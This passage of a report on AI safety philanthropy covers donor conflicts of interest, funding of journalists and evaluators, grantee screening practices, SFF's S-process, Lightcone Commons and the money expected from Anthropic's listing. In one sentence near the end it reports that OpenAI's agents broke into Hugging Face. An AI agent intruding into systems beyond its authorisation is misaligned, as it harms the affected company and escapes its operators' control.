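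Open Philanthropy pushed back in Fortune, saying that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organization supported nonpartisan work on both. In an earlier reply to press criticism, it had welcomed hard questions about everyone's incentives, including its own, and said it wanted more funders to join the field.

The maps are good evidence that a few donors pay for most of this work, which the donors don't dispute. But they do little to show that those donors created the public's distrust of AI. Many people worry about AI because of jobs, privacy or disinformation, and Weiss-Blatt deliberately excluded money spent on those subjects from the 2023 total.

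A more specific charge is that the donors profit from the rules they promote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accused the AI safety community of seeking regulation that would favour Anthropic. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond.

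The size of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that he and Tuna moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. It says this was only part of his holding, which it estimates at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, or $3 billion to $9 billion at Anthropic's January 2026 valuation.

Moving shares to a non-profit means Moskovitz can't keep the profit from them, but the conflict of interest remains because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

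The order of events counts against the idea that the shares explain the grants. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety in 2015 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, while Anthropic was founded in 2021. But an investment can still influence decisions made after it. One EA Forum writer thought that Anthropic shares held by people sympathetic to the movement might be worth $5–30 billion or more. The writer suggested that funders and grantees might go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more than it deserves, or adjust policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. This could happen without anyone giving an instruction, because grantees know who might fund them next.

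Personal ties add to the suspicion. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and says it will probably handle much of the money from Anthropic's planned share listing. The Next Web reported that Berger told Semafor the name "effective altruism" had "a lot of baggage at this point", although he defended its goal.

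### Grants to journalists and evaluators

A donor's conflict of interest is most serious when the grantee is supposed to scrutinise AI companies, including one in which the donor owns shares. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at established newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in its grants database, records $26.0 million in grants to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%) of this, and Tallinn gave another 8%.

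Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a hostile newsletter, listed the Los Angeles Times, NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian among the newsrooms that had taken on Tarbell's fellows for up to two years each. Crozier (2026) made a similar complaint in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, first reported this in Semafor, and Editor and Publisher reprinted the details under the same title. NPR, the American public broadcaster, was to receive $480,000 for a video podcast about AI and $250,000 for a desk covering politics, money and power. Tarbell's earlier grants had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, and the new ones would usually be between $50,000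 and $500,000.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said that one firewall separates Tarbell's donors from its work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it funds. Tarbell names every donor of more than $10,000, and its fellows control their own reporting. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's hosts, said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with his co-host's newsletter.

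These are sensible protections against a donor who wants to change a story, but they do less to keep donors from influencing which stories get written. Tarbell's priorities include reporting on the leading AI companies and their political influence, so a newsroom that wants another grant has a reason to do more of that reporting. Tarbell only asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, so some readers may never learn of it. This doesn't show that the fellows' articles are biased. A critic could test for bias by removing the names and comparing the articles with other reporters' coverage of the same events.

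OpenAI has also paid for journalism programmes, as Abu-Fadel notes, so the question is not peculiar to AI safety donors.

METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, was criticized for its closeness to Anthropic. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls it Anthropic's "favored" evaluator and compares the field to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation. It also objects to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that gets more than half its money from the US government, and to its chief executive's views on immigration.

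A working relationship with Anthropic is relevant to METR's independence, but a chief executive's opinion about borders is not evidence of whether a test result is accurate. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on companies for access, which gives them some influence even without a grant.

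### Who pays the critics

Many of the people attacking the funders had interests of their own. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin's newsletter, Transformer, itself has ties to Tarbell.

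Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on Twitter after a former Anthropic employee's public resignation in September 2026 set off a wave of concern about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or criticising METR, and found that all nine rose sharply immediately after the resignation. Accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House wrote many of the posts.

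Johnston runs a non-profit that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so he is not neutral either. He found the accounts by searching for people who promoted these arguments, so his sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. Even without coordination, one would expect a sudden rise after a major news event. He acknowledged that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some prominent critics had no known connection to the industry.

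The largest figures in the dispute came from a report by the Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group. A New York Post article reposted on Bubbles quoted the report's claim that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It also quoted Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, and who accused the network of "pushing AI doomerism". It isn't reasonable to treat the $5.9 billion as spending on AI warnings, because Coefficient Giving has supported global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research for more than a decade. Its AI safety grants in 2025, an unusually large year, came to about 7% of that sum.

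## 2026: How grantees are screened as the sums grow

The critics who mapped the field's grants could see who had received money, but seldom how carefully anyone had checked the recipients. Funders publish more about how they judge projects than about how they investigate people. By late 2026, Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees rich, so funders faced the prospect of far more grant money than their staff could vet.

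### What six funders disclose

In the table below, "not described" means that a funder's public account of its process does not cover the point. The funder may still have an internal rule.

| Funder | Who investigates | References and background checks | Conflicts of interest | What it publishes | When it can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its own staff | Legal checks before payment; references not described | Staff disclose ties internally; no public notes on personal ties since 2017 | A list of grants | Until the legal checks are complete, then under the grant's conditions |
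| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Part-time recommenders; whoever pays does the legal checks | Left to each recommender | Recommenders declare ties and cannot fund those applicants | Recommended grants; some recommenders stay anonymous | Until payment; later steps are up to the payer |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), closed August 2026 | Fund managers | Interviews and references for some unfamiliar applicants | Managers disclosed some ties in grant reports | Grant reports, with exceptions for privacy | Before payment; many agreements also let it reclaim money |
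| Manifund | The regrantor, then staff | Staff review legality and mission; references not described | Regrantors are named; further rules not described | Regrantor, recipient, amount and reasons | Until its charity approves the grant; later terms not described |
| Longview Philanthropy | Its own grantmakers, with outside experts | Track record and expert opinion; court and press searches not described | Not described | Reports on its public fund; much of its other reasoning is private | Not described |
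| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Its staff, with outside review "where appropriate" | Extra information on staff and history, except for groups it knows well | No specific rule on leaders' relatives | A list of grants | Until it sends a signed agreement |

Coefficient Giving makes payment conditional on legal checks. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it told applicants to one programme that awards depended on completing legal due diligence first. Such checks would not normally include a call to someone who used to work for the applicant.

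The LTFF published unusually detailed reasons for many of its grants, but not all. Bergal and colleagues reported that 52 grantees, who had received $1.41 million (about 12% of the money paid), asked to be left out of the fund's 2022–2023 report. The fund also showed grantees its reports before publication and could refer an applicant to a private donor if public reporting was a problem, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021). Applicants can have good reasons for wanting privacy, such as not wanting their current employer to learn that they plan to leave. But omitting a grant also hides it from readers who might recognise the name and know something the managers missed.

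Manifund took the opposite approach and made all its grant information public. This costs almost nothing and lets strangers point out a problem or an undisclosed friendship. It is less likely to bring out accusations against an applicant, since few people want to post those under a public proposal.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, has evaluated Longview and the LTFF. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) examined Longview's process with access to some of its internal files. Longview's staff fill in a standard template covering how a grant is supposed to work, its possible downsides and the track record of the people involved. They also consult experts and compare notes with other funders. Townsend judged the process solid and saw it working as intended in the grants he could examine.

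But Townsend had limited access. He saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, and only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it. One rejection is weak evidence of how well a screen works. Giving What We Can had also started the fund and written its publicity. Townsend disclosed this conflict of interest, and the organisation reduced it by giving up the publicity work. Each evaluation of this kind took about ten researcher-days, with much of that time spent on planning and correspondence.

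Small donors rely heavily on such evaluations, since it makes little sense to spend a week investigating where a few hundred dollars will go. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

Some grantmakers give money outside any institution's screening procedure. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes an individual grantmaker's preference for funding people they have already seen do good work, usually after at least a short call. Watching someone's work over months is better evidence of ability than a polished application, but it reveals little about how they treat their staff or keep their accounts.

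### SFF's S-process, step by step

SFF divides its money by a method called the S-process, in which several people score applicants separately and a program turns their scores into grants. It has changed over the years, but the main steps are these:

1. The funder chooses the recommenders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided twelve of them into a main track and two smaller ones, called Fairness and Freedom.
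2. Most applicants first seek a speculation grant, SFF's faster kind, to enter the round on an equal footing. A recommender can admit an application that lacks one, but must then evaluate it.
3. The recommenders skim every application and declare conflicts of interest. In a 2021 round they voted on each declared conflict. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the discussion or direct money there.
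4. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollar and how quickly the value falls as it receives more. They also write notes explaining their view.
5. They meet to discuss disagreements, choosing the topics by vote, and revise their estimates until a deadline.
6. The program lets the recommenders take turns. At each turn it gives a small sum, $1,000 in the 2021 round, to whichever applicant that recommender values most at the margin.
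7. Funders decide how much money to entrust to each recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also let them adjust the final amounts.

In an invented example, a recommender has $150,000 to divide between two groups. She thinks the first dollar to group A is worth 10 units of good, and that each further dollar is worth less, falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. For group B, she estimates that the first dollar is worth 6 and that the value reaches zero at $300,000. If *a* and *b* are the grants in thousands of dollars, the next dollar is worth 10 − *a*/20 at A and 6 − *b*/50 at B. The program gives the first $80,000 to A, at which point the next dollar is worth 6 at either group. It then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable at both. A receives $100,000 and B receives $50,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 5.

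Suppose a second recommender joins with another $150,000. He distrusts A's director, so he values A at zero and gives everything to B. A's grant then rises to about $143,000, because his money covers most of what the first recommender wanted B to have and leaves her more for A.

An objection therefore doesn't reduce a grant on its own. The second recommender can block funding for A only by persuading the first to lower her estimate or the funder to step in at the end. This is deliberate, and it works much better for disagreements about ideas than for evidence of dishonesty, which should count against an applicant no matter who finds it.

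With these curves, a group can also get more money by asking for more. Suppose group A had requested $400,000 and the recommender had accepted that as the point where extra money becomes useless. If funding still stopped when the next dollar was worth 5, A would receive $200,000 instead of $100,000, even if its plans were no better. Recommenders can correct for this, but in the 2021 round the straight line was the default and their corrections were incomplete.

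These steps don't require recommenders to call references, search court records or ask earlier funders what happened. Careful recommenders do some of this and can share what they find in the meetings. Whoever pays the grant then checks that it is legal. This may leave nobody specifically responsible for checking an applicant's past conduct.

In 2026 SFF also gave recommenders AI tools, including suggestions based on seven features of previously useful notes. Better notes make a recommender's reasoning easier to challenge, but they don't replace checking a grantee by phone.

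### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka opened a similar system to any approved donor. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where donors can choose projects themselves or defer to evaluators they trust. Habryka planned a round every three months and expected the first to distribute $15–25 million. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the largest funders. The LTFF and the ARM Fund, another fund for reducing AI risk, were to contribute about $2 million each.

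The process begins with a short application, for which Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lists four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistical details. A screening team reads and tags each application when it arrives. The platform also imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Evaluators can recommend people who never applied, but they must then supply basic information and do some due diligence to guard against fraud.

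Each evaluator then ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both. When two funders support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $3 million and the other has $1 million. Both are willing to fund the first $100,000 of a project, and the smaller funder is willing to go up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

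Habryka suggests that a new donor spend about ten hours getting to know the evaluators, or 50 if they want to choose the projects themselves. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours. Someone still has to investigate the applicants, but the donor can pay others to do it.

Funders can see all the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit money. This should reduce adverse selection, because a new funder can read why a better-informed evaluator passed over a project. But evaluators can restrict who sees a sensitive document, so the most serious warnings may reach only some of the funders.

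Shared evaluations can also lead everyone to repeat the first reader's mistake. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) raised this problem about the public review round and suggested collecting reviewers' private opinions before showing them the discussion. Matt Brooks, answering for the organisers, said they had considered hiding reviews from other reviewers but decided against it for that round. Comparing scores from before and after the discussion would take little effort and would show how much the reviewers copied each other.

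Lightcone Commons gives nobody a veto over another funder's grant, so one funder can refuse to support a controversial researcher while another pays. The platform's charity and company can decline to handle a grant, but the funder can still send the money directly. The platform's *The commons without the tragedy* objects that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations" of grantees to protect their own image.

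The weak point is how the process handles misconduct discovered late. At the end of a round, funders lock in their decisions and promise to pay within two months. A funder that doesn't pay is barred from all future rounds. This protects grantees from donors who change their minds for no good reason, but Habryka's description includes no exception for a donor who finds evidence of misconduct before paying. The platform does final due diligence on payments it handles, but Habryka expects very few applicants to fail it, which suggests that it checks formalities more than it reassesses the applicant.

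Some grants skip the quarterly round. A funder can give individuals a budget to spend immediately, and can review each grant, have staff apply a simple checklist, or send the money as soon as possible. If a project that received $10,000 this way later wins a grant in the quarterly round, the first $10,000 of that grant refills the individual's budget. This rewards people who find good projects early, and people who choose badly run out of money.

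Each grant carries a 5% fee, of which the platform receives 3% and the evaluators 2%. Paying evaluators is better than expecting volunteers to vet strangers in their spare time, but evaluators earn nothing for finding that an applicant should be turned down. An evaluator who directs $1 million receives $20,000 no matter how much they investigated. Their reputation should restrain them if funders learn how earlier grants turned out.

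In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had taken part in four SFF rounds, called the platform a strong implementation of an urgently needed idea. He was also one of its first evaluators. The platform's first round had been decided by November, but it was far too early to know whether the grants were good.

### A full screening sequence

None of the six funders in the table describes a process that covers every kind of failure. The sequence below would cover most kinds. The hours are rough estimates for one unfamiliar applicant and leave out the time needed to judge whether the project is any good.

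| Check | What it can catch | Hours, $20,000 grant | Hours, $2 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict declarations from everyone choosing the grantee | Favouritism | 0.25 | 2 |
| Legal identity and registration | False or ineligible recipients | 0.5 | 6 |
| Sanctions lists | Illegal payments | 0.25 | 2 |
| Directors, owners and former names | Hidden control, renamed organisations | 0.5 | 10 |
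| Press and court searches in the local language | Extremism, fraud, lawsuits | 1.5 | 20 |
| References the applicant did not choose | Mistreatment, dishonesty, poor work | 2 | 20 |
| Questions to earlier funders | Missing results, misused money | 0.5 | 6 |
| Agreement with instalments and termination terms | Losses after a problem appears | 0.5 | 14 |
| Reports and follow-up | Abandoned or diverted projects | 1 | 40 |
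| Total | | 7 | 120 |

The funder should finish the first seven checks before it promises money. It can do the quick ones first and drop any applicant who fails, so it makes the longer calls only for projects it seriously wants to support. For the invented association in Lisbon, an assistant could confirm the registration and compare the directors' names with sanctions lists in under an hour.

Searches on people should cover their other organisations and earlier names. The foundation behind Nya Dagbladet would have passed a check of its registration papers, but not an hour's reading of its editors' articles. For Lisbon, someone who reads Portuguese should do the search, or at least check a machine translation of anything alarming. They should read the original article or judgment, because a newspaper may report an accusation and never mention that a court rejected it. Access to court records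 varies between countries, so finding nothing is weak evidence of a clean record.

Funders should not rely only on references the applicant chooses. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes questions about applicants, including how strongly people they have worked with endorse them. The answer depends on who picks those people. For a $20,000 grant, a funder might call one person from the applicant's list and one former colleague who isn't on it. For $2 million, it could speak to several former employees, including someone who left early. Before calling anyone, the funder should ask the applicant whether any call would cause trouble, such as alerting a current employer. If a serious accusation comes up, the funder should let the applicant respond.

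Earlier funders can supply facts that no search will find. It is useful to ask them specific questions, such as whether the grantee delivered the promised work, whether the money was spent as intended, and whether they had concerns about the grantee's conduct. Asking generally whether the applicant is "any good" encourages the new funder to copy the earlier funder's taste.

Once a grant is approved, the grant agreement has to cover the risks that investigation can't rule out. Paying in instalments limits how much a funder can lose, but only if someone reads the grantee's report before sending the next payment. The termination terms should cover false statements in the application, misuse of money, illegal conduct and a change of leadership. They can also cover serious harm to the funder's reputation, but that clause needs limits, since a donor could otherwise use it to drop a group over an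 unpopular tenant or an embarrassing tweet. Written reasons, a chance to reply and a short period of continued salaries would make termination fairer to the staff.

At $60 an hour, the seven hours for a $20,000 grant cost $420, or 2.1% of the grant. The 120 hours for a $2 million grant cost $7,200, or less than 0.4%. On Lightcone Commons, the evaluators' 2% fee comes to $400 for the smaller grant and $40,000 for the larger, before any discount for big donors. At the same hourly rate, $400 would pay for less than seven hours of work, including reading the proposal.

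Investigating every applicant makes small grants even more expensive. If a fund spent the first 5.5 hours on every applicant and accepted 37% of them, the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2022 and early 2023, it would spend about 16 hours per grant made. That would cost close to 5% of a $20,000 grant. Checking only the finalists would bring the cost back towards 2%.

Even the seven-hour sequence is hard to sustain in a round of very small grants. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a 2026 round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, open to people without a legal entity. If every grant were $5,000, the sequence would take 1,400 hours and use up 8% of the money. A funder could reasonably do less for a student who needs $5,000 for a summer project, perhaps checking identity and sanctions, making one call and publishing the grant. Doing so little would be hard to defend for a $50,000 grant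 to someone who will supervise others.

### Resolution and conditional payment

Large grants leave more room for conditions. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus merged into, but almost a third of that, $52 million, depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs.

A fast-growing AI safety group may expect to hire 100 researchers and find only 60 good ones, or may discover that its experiments need fewer chips than planned. If it already has all the money, it has a reason to spend it anyway. Holding back part of the grant lets the funder pay only for growth that happens. The remaining $108 million gives Resolution enough certainty to sign leases and offer people long contracts.

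Such conditions have little to do with misconduct, since a director who bullied staff or misled the funder could still meet a hiring target. The number of hires is easy to count but not very informative, and a group that gets more money as it grows may lower its hiring standards. A funder could reduce that risk by looking at whom the group hired and what they produced before releasing the next part of the grant.

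### Anthropic's listing and the coming money

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares.

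Forecasts for American philanthropy as a whole are similarly large. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving put it at roughly $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that his figure is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

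Most of this money may go to other causes, such as global health, and some of it may never arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and pledges have no deadline unless the donor sets one. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Present funders would struggle to screen grantees for even a small share of this money. If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, almost five times what Coefficient Giving gave it in 2025. Giving that out in $20,000 grants would mean 100,000 grants and 700,000 hours of screening, which is full-time work for 350 people. Screening would take about 60 people if the grants were $2 million each. These figures don't include the time needed to judge the projects.

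*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, suggests that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours has an interest in recruiting people for these jobs and discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, but the small number of grantmakers relative to the new money supports its warning.

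Funders short of staff have a strong reason to make fewer, larger grants to groups they already know. This is safer in one way, since a $2 million grant is large enough to justify proper checks. But it leaves unfamiliar applicants with nowhere to apply and makes each mistake more expensive. The alternative is to give many individuals their own budgets for making grants, as the FTX Future Fund did.

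Short deadlines also make screening harder. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) called for about $10 million of proposals on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It promised a decision within eight weeks on grants that would mostly be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application was to take under an hour. A short form doesn't imply weak screening, and 120 hours of checks fit easily into eight weeks if somebody is available to do them, but a few staff can't do that many for each of several dozen finalists.

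The new money also depends on one industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. A fall of that size would cut the co-founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI, so other donors could lose money at the same time.

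A crash could also shrink the money for outside scrutiny of AI companies. Stan points to Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. One of Chen's commenters thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because AI progress would probably have slowed and safety funding would be worth less. But it could still hurt researchers who have left permanent jobs for two-year grants.

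A falling share price would repeat only part of what happened in 2022. Future payments might stop, but a grantee would normally keep money it had already received, because a donor who is poorer than expected has not defrauded anyone.

### Is the regranting of 2022 coming back?

Four days after the listing, Young (2026) wrote in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field might be returning to "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". Young set aside FTX's fraud and asked what grantmakers and the people around them had done wrong.

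The newer grant programmes partly resemble the FTX Future Fund's regranting, in which individuals also spent on their own judgement, with light review and a boom in one industry behind them. The Future Fund's regrantors made $31 million of grants and investments in four months, whereas 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million in the whole of 2025. *Regranting in 2026* proposed a programme similar to Manifund's with at least as much money, and Lightcone Commons' budgets for immediate grants could grow much faster.

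Manifund names its regrantors, while the Future Fund kept its list private. Austin Chen respected the reason for the secrecy, which was to stop people from changing their behaviour around regrantors, but thought the secrecy might not have worked. Young had heard that some groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and had heard at least one story of a regrantor choosing people they found attractive. The post gave no names or evidence, so the story is useful only as an example of the kind of conflict of interest a funder should ask about.

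Young suggested getting evaluators to declare such ties by running prediction markets on whether each Lightcone Commons evaluator would later be found to have hidden an important conflict. A market might reveal a suspicion that nobody wants to state openly, but it would also let anonymous traders damage someone's reputation without giving a reason. Somebody would still have to decide whether the conflict was important. It would be simpler to start with a written declaration that every funder can see before the round closes.

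Manifund's plans create a different conflict. It said many of its best regrantors had worked at AI laboratories, and it wanted laboratory employees to pay for part of their own regranting budgets now that they could sell shares. These employees know the research and can recognise good work early. But an employee who owns Anthropic stock has a conflict of interest when a watchdog that criticises Anthropic applies for money. The regrantor can step aside from that application, but it is harder to tell whether critics receive less because employees choose to fund other work.

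Young also thought Open Philanthropy should have set aside money before 2022 to investigate both Sam Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, however uncomfortable that would have been. The post invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for such work, including work on Lightcone Commons itself. A journalist paid by the platform would need a fixed grant that the platform couldn't cancel and the right to publish without its approval, and might still soften the reporting in the hope of another grant.

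Chen thought the more serious errors of 2022 were failures to fund good projects. This fits his earlier case for backing many long shots. If he is right, funders should worry more about their shortage of staff than about weak screening, though hiring more people to evaluate applicants would help with both.

### The proposal for an "AI safety court"

The discussion also returned to how funders should handle serious accusations, a problem they had not solved since the allegations against Nonlinear. A funder can investigate an accusation alone, trust somebody else's summary or ignore it. Young thought the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had been better than whatever would have replaced it, but acknowledged that others strongly disagreed. The post called for one or more new bodies to receive reports about people in AI safety.

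Chen wanted an "AI safety court" to hear disputes such as the one over Nonlinear. It would publish its verdicts and reasons, as American courts do, but would be much easier to use. Event organisers, shared offices and admissions committees could then consult the verdicts. He was glad that CEA's team existed but didn't think it tried to play this role, and it was meant more for effective altruism than for AI safety.

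A published verdict would have advantages over private warnings. The accused would know the allegations and could answer them. Funders would stop passing on different versions of the same story, and anyone the court cleared could show the ruling to funders who had heard a rumour.

The same openness might discourage people from coming forward. Young didn't know how to create a reporting system without a chilling effect, but thought having none was also bad. A former employee who still works in a field of a few thousand people may not want a public document describing her complaint, even without her name, because colleagues could guess who she is. But if the court kept her evidence secret, the accused could not answer it properly.

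A private court could not force anyone to testify or hand over bank records. It would have to decide whether to count silence against someone, although a person may stay silent on a lawyer's advice. It could also face a defamation suit if it published a finding that somebody had lied. Insurance and lawyers would help, but they would make the process slower and less like the easy alternative Chen had in mind.

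Hearing cases would be expensive too. Ben Pace spent 100 to 200 hours investigating Nonlinear, and basic facts remained in dispute. Ten cases at 200 hours each would occupy one investigator for a year, not counting time to hear the defence or an appeal. Coefficient Giving, SFF or Lightcone Commons would be the obvious organisations to pay for this, but they fund many of the people who would appear before the court, and they could face complaints themselves.

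If every funder followed one body's rulings, a single mistake could end a career in AI safety. Having several independent bodies would reduce that danger, though a determined accuser could then try each in turn. Funders could instead treat a ruling as evidence and read the reasons for it before deciding how it affects their own grant. A finding that a director withheld wages matters more to a funder paying for the director's staff than to one buying a finished dataset.

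Chen also suggests a mediation or arbitration service, which would avoid some of these problems because both sides would have to agree to take part. A funder could require grantees to agree to this as a condition of a grant, but that would not bind a former employee who had never signed anything, and who may be the person with the complaint.
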